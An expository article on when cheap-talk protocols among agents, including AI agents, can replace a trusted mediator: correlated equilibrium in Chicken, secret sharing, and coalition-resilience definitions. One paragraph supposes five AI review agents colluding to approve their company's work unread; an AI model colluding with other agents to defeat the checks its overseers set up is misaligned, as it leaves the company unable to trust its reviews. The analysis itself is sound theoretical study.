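# Collusion resistance of cheap talk among AI agents without a trusted mediator

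## What does a trusted mediator do, and how could talk replace it?

In game theory, a mediator is a trusted third party that receives private reports from a group of agents and sends each a private recommendation about how to act. An agent is anything that chooses among actions and does better under some outcomes than others, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. With a mediator's help, agents can often sustain agreements that they could not reach by acting separately. Without a mediator, they can still use cheap talk, which consists of messages exchanged before acting that bind nobody and do not themselves change payoffs. Since the 1980s, economists and cryptographers have studied when cheap talk can achieve what a mediator would, and how many members of a group can collude before cheap talk fails as a substitute.

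### A game in which a mediator helps

The usual example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each either yields or dares. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) uses the following payoffs, with the row driver's payoff first in each cell.

| | Column driver yields | Column driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| Row driver yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
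| Row driver dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without help, the natural prediction is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Chicken has three. In two of them, one driver dares and gets 7 while the other yields and gets 2. In the third, both drivers randomise independently. If the other driver yields with probability p, the expected payoff is 6p + 2(1 − p) from yielding and 7p from daring. These are equal at p = 2/3, so each driver yields two times in three and expects 14/3 (about 4.67), and the two crash in one round out of nine. Both drivers would do better than in this third equilibrium if both yielded, but that is not an equilibrium, because either could then dare and get 7 instead of 6.

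A mediator now joins the game with four cards. Two cards read "both yield", one reads "row dares, column yields", and one reads "row yields, column dares". The mediator draws a card at random and tells each driver only its own instruction. If both obey, each driver's expected payoff is 1/2 × 6 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 7 = 21/4, or 5.25, which is more than the 14/3 from independent randomising.

A driver gains nothing by disobeying the mediator. A driver that hears "dare" knows that the other driver heard "yield", so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A driver that hears "yield" knows that the mediator drew one of three cards. The other driver yields on two of them and dares on the third. Obeying therefore gives an expected payoff of 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/3, and daring gives 2/3 × 7 + 1/3 × 0, which is also 14/3.

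Game theorists call such a lottery a correlated equilibrium: a distribution over joint actions from which no single agent gains by disobeying its private recommendation. For two agents the condition reads as follows. Let p(a, b) be the probability that the mediator recommends a to the first agent and b to the second, and let u be the first agent's payoff. Then for every recommendation a and every alternative a′,

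Σ p(a, b) × [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0, summing over b,

and the same must hold for the second agent. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies these inequalities, but other distributions do too, as the four cards show.

The tie in the "yield" case arises because the four cards give the highest expected payoff of any symmetric lottery that the drivers will obey. Let q be the probability of "both yield", and split the rest evenly between the other two outcomes. Each driver's expected payoff, 9/2 + 3q/2, rises with q, but a driver that hears "yield" will obey only if q is at most 1/2, and at exactly 1/2 it is indifferent. Aumann gave each of the three outcomes probability 1/3. This lowers each driver's expected payoff slightly, to 5, but a driver that hears "yield" now does strictly better by obeying, with an expected payoff of 4 rather than 3.5 from daring.

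Human subjects are more likely to follow recommendations that come from a correlated equilibrium, but they do not always do so. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, review a Chicken experiment by Duffy and Feltovich in which subjects followed about 75% of the recommendations that came from a correlated equilibrium and 53% of those that did not. It is less clear why subjects did not follow the other quarter of the equilibrium recommendations. They may have misjudged the conditional probabilities or doubted that the other player was rational.

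### Why each agent may see only its own part

Suppose the row driver sees the whole card. Half the time the card says "both yield", so the row driver knows that daring will give it 7 instead of 6, and it dares. Its expected payoff rises from 5.25 to 5.75, while the column driver's falls from 5.25 to 3.25. The column driver cannot protect itself by disobeying too. Whenever the column driver is told to yield, the row driver is now certain to dare, so disobeying would give the column driver 0 instead of 2. It can avoid this loss only by refusing to use such a mediator.

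If both drivers see the card, "both yield" no longer works, because each would dare if it expected the other to yield. A public lottery can only choose among the Nash equilibria, and the best of these gives the two drivers a total of 28/3 (about 9.33), compared with 10.5 under private recommendations.

Hubáček and Yeo's *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts* uses deposits in place of privacy. The deposits are held by a smart contract, a program on a blockchain whose code anyone can read. In the paper's Chicken example, each driver deposits 10 coins and the contract publicly announces "both yield". After the game each driver reports on the other, and the contract destroys the deposit of any driver reported for cheating. A driver that dares would end with 7 − 10 = −3, so both yield and get 6. But the deposits change the payoffs, so this is no longer cheap talk, and it requires agents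 that can deposit something they value.

### Why there may be no mediator to ask

Both drivers must trust the mediator to draw honestly and leak nothing. In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018) suggest that three companies in a negotiation can perhaps hire an auditing firm as their mediator. But they add that alliances on the internet shift constantly, so a group may not have time to hire a mediator, even if it can find one that all its members trust.

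AI agents that act for different owners are in much the same position. If two purchasing agents work for rival firms, any mediator they might use belongs to one of the firms, the marketplace where they trade, or the developer of one of the underlying models. Whoever runs it sees every report and recommendation, and may have a stake in the result. In Chicken, a driver who peeks at the card gains half a point, and the other loses two. The loser would also find the leak hard to prove from a single round, because an honest mediator would sometimes tell one driver to yield and the other to dare.

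Cheap talk still requires trust. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their protocols rely on communication lines that nobody can intercept and, in some cases, on an agreed list of cryptographic keys. They claim only that agents may find these easier to trust than a mediator.

### The two jobs that talk must do

Without a mediator, the agents have to draw the joint action with the right probabilities, and each must learn only its own part of the draw. Either job is easy alone. To make a fair draw, the agents can each pick a whole number from 0 to 3, announce their numbers simultaneously, add them, and keep the remainder after division by 4. If even one agent picked at random, all four remainders are equally likely, and each can stand for one of the mediator's cards, but everyone sees which card was drawn. To keep the parts private, one agent could draw the card and tell each of the others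 only its own instruction, but that agent would see the whole card and could choose the one it liked best. The agents therefore need a way to draw a card at random without any of them seeing the whole card.

Secret sharing makes this possible. It splits a value into shares so that a set number of them reveal it and fewer reveal nothing. The usual construction, due to the cryptographer Adi Shamir, hides the value in a polynomial. Suppose the secret is 4 and the arithmetic wraps around at 7, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. The dealer picks a random slope, say 5, and forms the line f(x) = 4 + 5x. Four agents receive one point each:

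- f(1) = 9, which wraps to 2
- f(2) = 14, which wraps to 0
- f(3) = 19, which wraps to 5
- f(4) = 24, which wraps to 3

Any two agents can draw the line through their two points and read off f(0) = 4. One agent alone learns nothing about the secret, because each of the seven possible secrets fits its share with exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random. For example, the first agent's share, 2, fits a secret of 0 with slope 2 and a secret of 1 with slope 1. To require three shares instead of two, the dealer uses a quadratic, and in general a polynomial of degree d requires d + 1 shares.

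Agents that hold shares of two secrets can also get shares of their sum, by each adding its own two shares. This lets the group create a random number that no agent knows. Each agent picks a random number and deals out shares of it, then adds up the shares it holds, and the results are shares of the total. Once the group holds shares of the row driver's recommendation, the other agents send their shares to the row driver, so only it can reconstruct the recommendation. Turning a hidden total into hidden recommendations takes more work, because the agents must also multiply shared values without revealing them.

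The protocols assume different means of communication. A private channel carries a message between two agents without letting anyone else read it. A broadcast channel guarantees that all agents receive the same message. With private channels alone, a sender can tell two agents different things. A digital signature lets an agent prove to others who sent a message, provided they all use the same list of public keys, known as a public-key infrastructure (PKI).

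### From Aumann to Ben-Porath

*Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974) introduced correlated equilibrium. In one of its examples, each player has three actions, and the best Nash equilibrium pays each player 14/3. Aumann adds a device that picks A, B or C with equal probability, tells the first player only whether it picked A, and tells the second only whether it picked C. With this information, the players can get 5 each. The article doesn't explicitly include a mediator. Forges and Ray explain that the idea of a mediator who recommends actions comes from a later result, which shows that a mediator who tells each player what to do can produce any outcome that some such device can.

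The problem of removing the mediator first appeared as a question about a card game. In *Mental Poker with Three or More Players*, Bárány and Füredi (1983) asked how people who can only talk by telephone could deal a fair hand of poker. A dealer does the same job as a mediator, making a joint random draw and letting each player see only their own part.

Forges (1990), in *Universal Mechanisms*, treated games in which players also hold private information, so a mediator would collect reports before making recommendations. For four or more players, she constructed a single scheme of conversation that replaces every such mediator, for any game and any solution the players want to reach. Her main result still requires a correlated equilibrium of the enlarged game. Bárány (1992), in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune*, filled this gap by proving that four or more players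 can make the random draw themselves, with each learning only its own component. Every correlated equilibrium of their game is then a Nash equilibrium of a longer game that adds only conversation. In this literature, such a conversation is called an implementation of the mediator, meaning a cheap-talk strategy that yields the same distribution of actions and is itself an equilibrium of the required kind.

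Laclau, Vida and Āzacis (2024) restate the core of Bárány's protocol in *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information*. It can be illustrated with the four cards of Chicken if two bystanders with nothing at stake join the two drivers. Agent 2 picks a card number at random and tells agent 4. Agent 1 picks a random reshuffling of the four numbers and tells agent 3. Applying the reshuffling to agent 2's number gives the number of the card that counts. Agents 1 and 3 know only the reshuffling, and agents 2 and 4 know only the original number, so nobody knows the card. In further rounds, the agents pass on pieces of this information, disguised by more random reshufflings, until each can work out its own instruction and nothing more.

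An agent gains nothing by cheating alone. If agent 2 picks its number with a bias, the card stays random as long as agent 1 reshuffles at random, and vice versa. After these opening choices, two agents send each message, so the others can detect a single agent's lie because it conflicts with the honest version. To let the agents recover from a lie as well, Laclau and colleagues have them run eleven versions of the protocol in parallel, including one for each agent in which that agent never speaks. Once the others have identified the liar, they can fall back on a version it could not have corrupted.

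With three agents there are fewer honest parties to check a message against. Ben-Porath showed in 1998 how preplay messages could replace the mediator in games without private information. In 2003 he claimed that three agents were enough if they had a punishment strategy, meaning actions by the remaining agents that leave every deviator worse off than in the agreed equilibrium. His protocol finished within a fixed number of rounds. Abraham and colleagues proved that no such protocol can work for all three-player games, because with a fixed limit there is some point at which the punishment no longer deters deviation. Three agents with a punishment strategy are still enough for Nash equilibrium if the conversation has no fixed limit on rounds. Ben-Porath had aimed at sequential equilibrium, a stricter standard under which agents must also have reason to carry out their strategies after someone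 has deviated. For that standard, *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) reports that his 2021 correction covers games with more than three players.

Cryptographers meanwhile studied the same problem as secure multiparty computation, in which each party holds a private input and together they compute a function of all the inputs while revealing nothing beyond the result. Yao gave a method for two parties in 1982, and Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson extended it to larger groups in 1987. Both methods assume that the parties cannot solve certain hard computational problems. In 1988 Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, and independently Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård, removed that assumption, provided that fewer than a third of the parties misbehave. Cryptographers assume that a misbehaving party may do anything, whereas economists assume that it deviates only when it gains.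 Abraham and colleagues judge the protocol of Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson stronger than the later results of Forges and Bárány because it also withstands groups of deviators.

The four-agent protocol is vulnerable to collusion. Agent 1 knows the reshuffling and agent 2 knows the number, so if they share what they know, they learn the whole card. If agent 1 is a driver and agent 2 a bystander, the driver gets the look at the card that was worth half a point, and can share the gain with the bystander. This doesn't contradict Bárány's theorem, because Nash equilibrium and correlated equilibrium consider only one deviator at a time. Protection against coalitions requires a stronger notion of equilibrium that accounts for what a whole coalition can gain. Abraham and colleagues explain that, by this standard, talk can replace any mediator if fewer than a third of the agents collude, or fewer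 than half if the agents know one another's payoffs and have a punishment strategy.

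## When is an agreement safe from a coalition?

"Collusion" can mean two different things when agents work for somebody else. Suppose a company has five AI agents check one another's work, and all five collude against the company by agreeing to approve everything unread. If two of them then secretly break the agreement, say by reporting the other three for a reward, those two are colluding against the rest of the group. The theorems about cheap talk cover only the second kind of collusion, where a coalition breaks an agreement the whole group has made. They take the agreement as given, so a protocol that resists any two deviators protects an agreement to approve everything unread just as well as an agreement to check honestly.

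### Resilience and immunity

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) describes a game in which an agreement is safe from a single agent but not from a pair. Each agent in a group picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, each gets 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two get 2 each and the others get nothing. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. Everyone picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium because an agent who switches to 1 alone gets nothing, but any two who switch together get 2 each instead of 1.

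An agreement can also fail without anyone gaining. In another of Halpern's examples, several agents are bargaining, and each gets 2 if they all stay. If any leave, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition of any size gains by leaving, but if a single agent leaves by mistake, or for reasons of its own, everyone who stays gets 0.

The formal definitions treat these two dangers separately. Let σ be the agreed strategies and uᵢ(σ) agent i's expected payoff when everyone follows them. Let uᵢ(K:τ) be its expected payoff when the agents in a set K switch to some joint plan τ while everyone else keeps to σ. Then:

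- σ is **k-resilient** if no coalition K of at most k agents has a plan τ with uᵢ(K:τ) > uᵢ(σ) for every i in K.
- σ is **strongly k-resilient** if no such coalition has a plan τ with uᵢ(K:τ) > uᵢ(σ) for even one i in K.
- σ is **t-immune** if uᵢ(T:τ) ≥ uᵢ(σ) for every set T of at most t agents, every plan τ and every agent i outside T.
- σ is **(k,t)-robust** if it is t-immune and there are no separate sets K and T, of at most k and t agents, with a plan τ such that uᵢ(K∪T:τ) > uᵢ(T:τ) for every i in K.

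If the agents hold private information, coalition members pool it, and the tests apply to every combination of facts they might hold. With k = 1 and t = 0, robustness is Nash equilibrium. Approximate versions ignore any gain of at most a small amount ε.

The t agents in these definitions are what cryptographers call Byzantine agents, which may behave in any way. Abraham and colleagues prefer to think of them as rational agents whose payoffs nobody else knows. In Halpern's example, 1% of the hosts on the file-sharing network Gnutella supplied nearly half of all responses, perhaps because they enjoyed sharing, although it seemed only to disadvantage them.

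An agreement can be both k-resilient and t-immune without being (k,t)-robust. Suppose a guard can lock a safe or leave it open, and gets the same payoff either way. A thief who tries the safe gains 1 if it is open and loses 1 if it is locked. They agree that the guard will lock the safe and the thief will stay away. Neither gains by breaking the agreement alone, and neither can hurt the other, so the agreement is 1-resilient and 1-immune. But if the guard leaves the safe open for any reason, the thief gains by trying it, so the agreement is not (1,1)-robust. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) requires that once the t agents' strategies are fixed, whatever they are, the other agents' strategies are k-resilient in the game that remains.

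### Must every member gain?

If the guard and the thief act together, the thief gains 1 and the guard gains nothing. The agreement is 2-resilient because the guard has no reason to take part, but it is not strongly 2-resilient because the thief still gains.

Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, argue that a coalition's deviation should count only if every member gains. They reject counting deviations from which one member gains and none loses, because such a coalition has no clear incentive to form. Strong resilience counts these deviations and also those that leave some members worse off.

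Abraham and colleagues give three reasons for using the stronger test anyway. One agent may have hijacked the others, as happens on computer networks. It may be able to threaten them, or it may gain so much that it can persuade them with a side payment, a transfer of something valuable such as money or computing time. For example, if the thief gives the guard 0.3, both gain.

These reasons support different tests. A side payment can hold a coalition together only if its members gain in total, because otherwise the winners cannot compensate the losers. Hijacking and threats can hold one together without a total gain. An agent that controls two others will sacrifice them both for a small gain of its own. So strong resilience is the right standard where one party may control several agents, while a test of the coalition's total gain is enough where the members are independent and can pay one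 another.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that side payments could instead be included in the game's payoffs, but they sometimes find it more convenient to work with strong resilience directly. They obtain the same limits on how many deviators cheap talk can tolerate for strong and ordinary resilience, but neither set of theorems implies the other. A protocol that preserves strong resilience starts from a stronger agreement and ends with a stronger one, so it is not guaranteed to preserve ordinary resilience.

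### Why coalitions get a private channel

A coalition may be harmless only because its members cannot talk. In a four-agent game adapted from Abraham and colleagues, agents 1 and 2 each have a private type, 0 or 1, and all combinations are equally likely. Agents 3 and 4 can each pass or guess agent 1's type. Each receives 1 for passing, 5 for a correct guess and −5 for a wrong one. Agents 1 and 2 take no action. Both receive agent 3's payoff if agent 2's type is 0, and agent 4's payoff if it is 1.

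If agents 3 and 4 both pass, everyone gets 1. Without messages, a guess is right half the time and yields 0 on average, so before the agents learn their types, no coalition can expect to gain by deviating. But if agent 1 reveals its type to agent 3 in a single private message, agent 3 guesses correctly and gets 5. Agents 1 and 2 get 5 when agent 2's type is 0 and 1 when its type is 1, for an average of 3. All three can expect more than the 1 they get from passing, so passing is no longer safe.

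The original version also gives every agent an action that leaves everyone with −1. This undermines the example, because agent 1 can use the action in place of a message. If agent 1 takes it whenever its type is 1, and agents 3 and 4 always guess 0, each of the three expects (5 − 1)/2 = 2 without communicating. The simpler game makes the same point without this problem.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the definitions must let the members of every coalition talk freely with each other. In the formulas above, uᵢ(K:τ) is therefore the payoff when K's members can exchange messages that no outsider can read and that do not themselves reduce payoffs, even if the original game has no channels. One reason is that agents that plan a deviation together will probably also talk while carrying it out. The other is that cheap talk itself supplies the channels. If passing counted as safe with a mediator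 only because the agents could not talk, no cheap-talk protocol could be equally safe, since agent 1 can send agent 3 its type in any such protocol.

Some cryptographers have instead tried to stop coalition members from communicating. Abraham and colleagues describe protocols that use idealised envelopes and ballot boxes to prevent collusion when the members cannot communicate in the game with the mediator, but these devices cannot be built under standard computational assumptions. It is more cautious to assume that coalition members can communicate. This assumption rules out some agreements that would survive among agents that really cannot talk, but nobody has to prove that the agents have no hidden way to communicate.

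### Which deviations would hold together?

The four-card lottery in Chicken is not 2-resilient, because the drivers both do better if they both ignore their cards and yield. But neither can rely on the other to keep to that plan. Game theorists disagree about whether such a deviation should count against an agreement.

Aumann's strong equilibrium requires that no coalition of any size can deviate in a way that benefits all its members. k-resilience requires the same only for coalitions of up to k members, a limit that Abraham and colleagues justify by the difficulty of coordinating a large coalition. Despite its name, strong equilibrium is thus closer to ordinary k-resilience than to strong k-resilience. Aumann introduced it in 1959, and in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (1960) he recalls using it to study games that the same players repeat many times.

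Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, start from players who can discuss their strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments. Any agreement among such players has to be self-enforcing, and the same applies to an agreement to deviate. Moreno and Wooders extend the resulting definition to correlated strategies. It builds up from the smallest coalitions:

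- Any deviation by a single agent is self-enforcing.
- A larger coalition's deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller group within the coalition has a further self-enforcing deviation from which all of that group gain.
- An agreement is coalition-proof if no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation from which all its members gain.

The drivers' plan to yield together fails this test because each driver alone would abandon it, so it does not make the four cards unsafe. Aumann's own lottery, which gives each of the three outcomes probability 1/3, is less safe. Moreno and Wooders point out that both drivers would rather switch to the four cards, which raise their average payoff from 5 to 5.25, and that neither would then disobey their card. The four cards are coalition-proof because no correlated equilibrium of Chicken gives both drivers more.

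This verdict depends on when the drivers can talk. Moreno and Wooders let coalitions plan before the mediator's recommendations arrive, and let members hand their sealed recommendations to their own new mediator. Einy and Peleg had proposed a rival definition in which coalitions plan only after the agents have read their recommendations. A driver told to dare then expects 7, the highest payoff in the game, and has no reason to renegotiate, so Aumann's lottery is safe from coalitions under that definition.

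Coalition-proofness suits independent agents that cannot hold one another to a promise, because it ignores threats that a coalition's members would not carry out. It is too lenient when the members can bind themselves, either by contract or because one party controls them all. For example, two drivers who answer to the same owner can both yield and keep the payoff of 6.

The definition of coalition-proof equilibrium may also be too strict. *Universal Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* argues that the definition checks a deviation only against further deviations inside the coalition, although some members might also defect with outsiders. A deviation that passes the internal check could therefore still fail. Greenberg (1989), in *Deriving strong and coalition-proof nash equilibria from an abstract system*, describes both strong and coalition-proof equilibria in one framework. Strong equilibria are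 the agreements to which no coalition objects. Coalition-proof equilibria form a set in which an objection counts only if it leads to another member of the set.

The dispute matters less for the limits of cheap talk. Abraham and colleagues state that their impossibility results also apply to the coalition-proof definitions, because of the structure of the games in their proofs.

### When no agreement is safe

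Nash showed that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but many games have no agreement that is safe from coalitions. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents each cooperate or defect. They get 0.6 each if both cooperate and 0.2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each agent gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so it has a reason to break any agreement under which it ever cooperates. The only agreement left is that both always defect, and both agents would gain by breaking it together and cooperating. So no agreement is 2-resilient, even with a mediator.

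The failure can occur even when the deviators are a minority. If three bystanders with nothing at stake join the game, the pair makes up only two of the five players, and there is still no 2-resilient agreement.

Correlating agents' choices can sometimes make an agreement safe from coalitions. In a game that Moreno and Wooders analyse, three agents each choose heads or tails. If all three match, agents 1 and 2 win a penny each from agent 3, and otherwise agent 3 wins a penny from each of them. In every Nash equilibrium of this game, agents 1 and 2 can gain by coordinating. Suppose instead that the agreement has agents 1 and 2 both choose heads or both choose tails, with equal probability, while agent 3 chooses at random. Everyone then breaks even on average, and no coalition can do better. This agreement is strong in Aumann's sense, and it works because agents 1 and 2 share a coin flip that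 agent 3 cannot see.

In other games, no agreement passes even the more lenient test. Moreno and Wooders take a three-agent example from Einy and Peleg in which any two agents can secure 5 between them and leave the third with nothing. The pair always splits the 5 into 3 and 2. Agent 1 gets the 3 when paired with agent 2, agent 2 when paired with agent 3, and agent 3 when paired with agent 1. Under any agreement, the worst-off agent gets at most a third of 5 (about 1.67), so it can gain by taking 2 in a pair with the partner that would get 3. That partner has no reason to leave the pair, because 3 is the highest payoff in the game. Moreno and Wooders show that the agent getting 2 has no reason to leave either. For every correlated equilibrium, then, some pair would gain by abandoning it, so the game has no coalition-proof agreement.

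If no agreement is safe from a coalition when agents have a mediator, no cheap-talk protocol can make one safe without a mediator. Abraham and colleagues note that agents with a mediator can always ignore it and talk to one another, so any equilibrium they can reach by cheap talk is also available with a mediator. Theorems that let talk replace a mediator therefore start from an agreement that is already robust with the mediator. Halpern warns that such agreements are not guaranteed to exist when the standard is stricter than Nash equilibrium, although they do exist in a number of games of interest.

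### Reducing the gain from collusion

Where no agreement is perfectly safe, a designer can look for the one that gives coalitions least to gain. Liu and colleagues measure a coalition's gain by the average over its members, which suits coalitions that can make side payments. They then choose the distribution π over joint actions that minimises the largest such gain,

max over K and a′ of (1/|K|) × Σ [uᵢ(K:a′) − uᵢ(π)], summing over i in K,

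where a′ is a fixed joint action for the coalition K. Such a minimum always exists.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best choice is to toss a coin to decide which agent cooperates and which defects. Each agent then averages 0.5, compared with 0.2 under mutual defection. An agent could gain 0.1 on average by always defecting instead, and the pair could gain 0.1 each if both always cooperated. If the agreement were mutual defection, the pair could gain 0.4 each by cooperating. The coin toss is therefore less tempting to break, but an agent told to cooperate still knows that the other will defect and that it would do better by defecting too. The agreement holds only if agents will pass up an average gain of 0.1, half of what each gets under mutual defection.

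Liu and colleagues prove that finding the least tempting agreement is NP-hard even when only single agents deviate, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for all games. The difficulty depends on how closely the agents' payoffs are connected. This can be measured by the treewidth of a graph that links two agents whenever both can affect the payoff of some third agent, or of one of the two. The treewidth is 1 if the graph is a tree and n − 1 if all n agents are linked to each other. With A actions per agent, the paper's algorithm takes time that grows roughly as A to the power of the treewidth. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no algorithm can do substantially better. Agents that trade at a common price all affect one another, so even a single market is the worst case, with a treewidth of n − 1.

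The running time also grows with the number of coalitions to check. Fifty agents can form about 500 trillion coalitions of fewer than 25 members, so in practice the designer can check only small ones. In random games with many agents, Liu and colleagues checked only single agents and pairs. They found that the outcomes of standard learning algorithms became more vulnerable to deviations by these as the number of agents grew.

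In a longer version from April 2026, Liu and colleagues extend the method to the largest gain of any member, which corresponds to strong resilience. But minimising the smallest gain within a coalition, which corresponds to ordinary resilience, is intractable even in small games. None of these measures covers coalitions that adapt their actions to the recommendations their members receive, because the deviations are fixed in advance. Pooling those recommendations is one of the main advantages of colluding against a mediator.

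A designer who can change the game can also protect an agreement by adding actions that tempt coalition members to betray one another. *Making a Nash Equilibrium Resilient to Coalitions* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2024) gives an example in which three pirates share 300 coins equally unless exactly two of them defect, in which case those two take 150 each. Cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, but any two pirates gain by defecting together. The designer therefore adds an action called Betray. If one pirate betrays while exactly one other defects, the betrayer takes all 300 coins. If exactly two betray, they kill each other and the third takes everything. Two pirates who plan to defect together can no longer trust each other, because either could get 300 coins instead of 150 by betraying the other.

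The result is a semi-strong equilibrium, which means that if a deviation benefits every member of a coalition, at least one member would want to abandon it on its own. Geffner and Tennenholtz prove that a designer can achieve this for any Nash equilibrium of any game with bounded payoffs. When each agent's agreed action is certain, the designer only needs to add one action, reporting a deviation. In *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, an agent that reports a deviation gets more than the original game's highest payoff, and the deviators get less than its lowest. An agent that makes a false report is punished like a deviator. When agents randomise, an unexpected action may still follow the agreement, so the designer instead lets them bet on what the others will do.

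The method turns a cheap-talk protocol that resists one deviator into one that resists coalitions of any size, in the semi-strong sense. Four agents are then enough to replace a mediator if messages arrive in regular rounds, and five are enough if messages can arrive at any time. But the method works only against coalitions whose members would cheat one another. An agent that is controlled by a hijacker or shares an owner with the rest of the coalition has no reason to report its partners. The new actions must also carry real rewards and penalties, so they require more than talk, as do the deposits in the smart-contract version of Chicken.

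## How can agents do the mediator's work when fewer than half deviate?

A mediator calculates its recommendations. In Chicken, it can pick its card with two fair random bits, r and s. If r is 0, both drivers yield. If r is 1, the row driver dares when s is 0 and the column driver dares when s is 1. Writing 1 for "dare" and 0 for "yield", the row driver's instruction is r × (1 − s) and the column driver's is r × s. A group can therefore do this mediator's job if it can add and multiply numbers that none of its members can see. Such a group can also do the job of any mediator that a computer program could replace, because programs reduce to "and", which is multiplication of bits, and "not", which is subtraction from 1.

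### Computing a recommendation on shares

Suppose n agents want to be safe from coalitions of up to k members. They use Shamir's scheme with polynomials of degree k, so k + 1 shares reveal a secret and k shares reveal nothing. They then take these steps:

1. Each agent deals out shares of its private information, if it has any, and of some random bits.
2. The agents compute shares of every recommendation, one addition or multiplication at a time.
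3. They reveal each recommendation to its owner and to nobody else.

None of this stops an agent from entering false information at the start. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, give the example of agents who each hold a private bit and want to know whether the number of 1s is odd. An agent that lies about its bit makes the answer wrong for everyone, but it can correct the answer for itself because it knows it lied. The same lie could fool a mediator, so the problem is in the original agreement, and talk cannot be expected to fix it.

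To make a fair random bit, each agent contributes a bit, and the group combines the bits by "exclusive or", which for two bits x and y is x + y − 2xy. The result is fair if even one agent chose its bit at random.

Multiplying shared values is harder than adding them. Suppose three agents hold shares of two secrets, 2 and 3, with k = 1 and arithmetic that wraps around at 7. The dealers used the lines 2 + x and 3 + 2x, so the agents hold 3, 4 and 5 as shares of the first secret and 5, 0 and 2 as shares of the second. Each agent multiplies its two shares, which gives 1, 0 and 3. These are points on the product of the two lines, a quadratic whose value at x = 0 is 2 × 3 = 6. For any quadratic, the value at 0 is three times the value at 1, minus three times the value at 2, plus the value at 3. Here that is 3 − 0 + 3 = 6.

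The agents now need shares of 6 that lie on a line again. Each agent deals out shares of its own product on a fresh random line. Each agent then computes three times the share it got from agent 1, minus three times the share from agent 2, plus the share from agent 3. The results are shares of 6 on a new random line, and no agent has learned anything about 2, 3 or 6. Multiplication doubles the degree of the polynomial from k to 2k, so this method needs at least 2k + 1 agents. Full protocols also check that each agent dealt consistent shares and multiplied correctly.

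*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) uses masks to reveal a recommendation privately. The row driver contributes an extra random bit, the mask, at the start, and the agents compute the exclusive or of the mask and the row driver's instruction. They can announce the result openly because only the row driver knows the mask and can remove it.

### Correcting a false share or only noticing it

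When the agents pool their shares to reveal a value, deviators can send false ones. With seven agents and coalitions of up to two, the polynomials are quadratics, and an agent that collects all the shares has seven points, at least five of which lie on the true quadratic. No other quadratic can pass through five of the seven points, because at least three of those five would also lie on the true quadratic, and two different quadratics share at most two points. The agent can therefore find the one quadratic that fits at least five points and use it to calculate the correct value. For large groups, a method from coding theory called Reed–Solomon decoding finds the polynomial quickly, without trying every combination of points.

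In general, a rival polynomial would have to fit n − k points, of which at least n − 2k are honest. That is impossible when n − 2k > k, so correction works whenever n > 3k. Each agent can correct the errors alone, without agreeing with the others about who lied. Abraham and colleagues conclude that in this range the agents need neither punishment nor knowledge of one another's payoffs, and that the conversation can end after a fixed number of rounds.

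With five agents and coalitions of up to two, the honest agents can still tell that somebody lied but can no longer work out the secret. Suppose the secret is 4, the quadratic is 4 + 5x + 2x², again with arithmetic that wraps around at 7, and agents 4 and 5 lie.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Share sent | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
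| Value on 6 + 2x + 3x² | 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Four of the five shares now fit a quadratic that gives 6 as the secret, so agent 3, which told the truth, looks like the liar. The two liars could do this without knowing anyone else's share. They only had to add (x − 1)(x − 2) to their own, since that expression is zero for agents 1 and 2.

But they cannot avoid being noticed. The three honest agents' shares determine a quadratic, so if even one other share is false, no quadratic fits all five. The same argument works whenever at least k + 1 agents are honest, that is, when n > 2k.

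Agents that can detect a lie but not correct it must deter it, so the protocol relies on a punishment strategy. The punishment must hurt every member of the coalition, however well they play and whatever information they pool. In Chicken, a driver can punish the other by daring, which leaves the other with at most 2 instead of 5.25. Since the honest agents may not know who lied, the punishment has to work against any coalition of up to k agents, and it may also hurt innocent ones. Agents must also be willing to carry out the punishment, which the theorems about Nash equilibrium assume.

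### Why a known last round is dangerous

A threat works only on an agent that still has something to lose. Abraham and colleagues use a game in which that loss is easy to calculate. Five agents hold shares of a secret bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and any three shares reveal it. Each agent then names the bit. If all of them are right, each gets 1. An agent that is wrong gets −3, and an agent that is right while another is wrong gets 2. A mediator would collect the shares and tell everyone the bit at the same time, so each would get 1.

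The punishment in this game is for everyone to name 0. Two deviators that don't know the bit then do best by naming 1. Half the time they are right and the others are wrong, so they get 2, and half the time they get −3. Their average is −1/2, below the 1 they would have had without deviating.

Suppose the agents exchange their shares in a round that everybody knows is the last. Two deviators send false shares but receive three honest ones in the same round, so they learn the bit. The other three agents see that the shares don't fit together and fall back on naming 0, which is wrong half the time. The deviators get 2 when 0 is wrong and 1 when it is right, for an average of 1.5. The punishment fails because the deviators already know the bit by the time anyone can start it.

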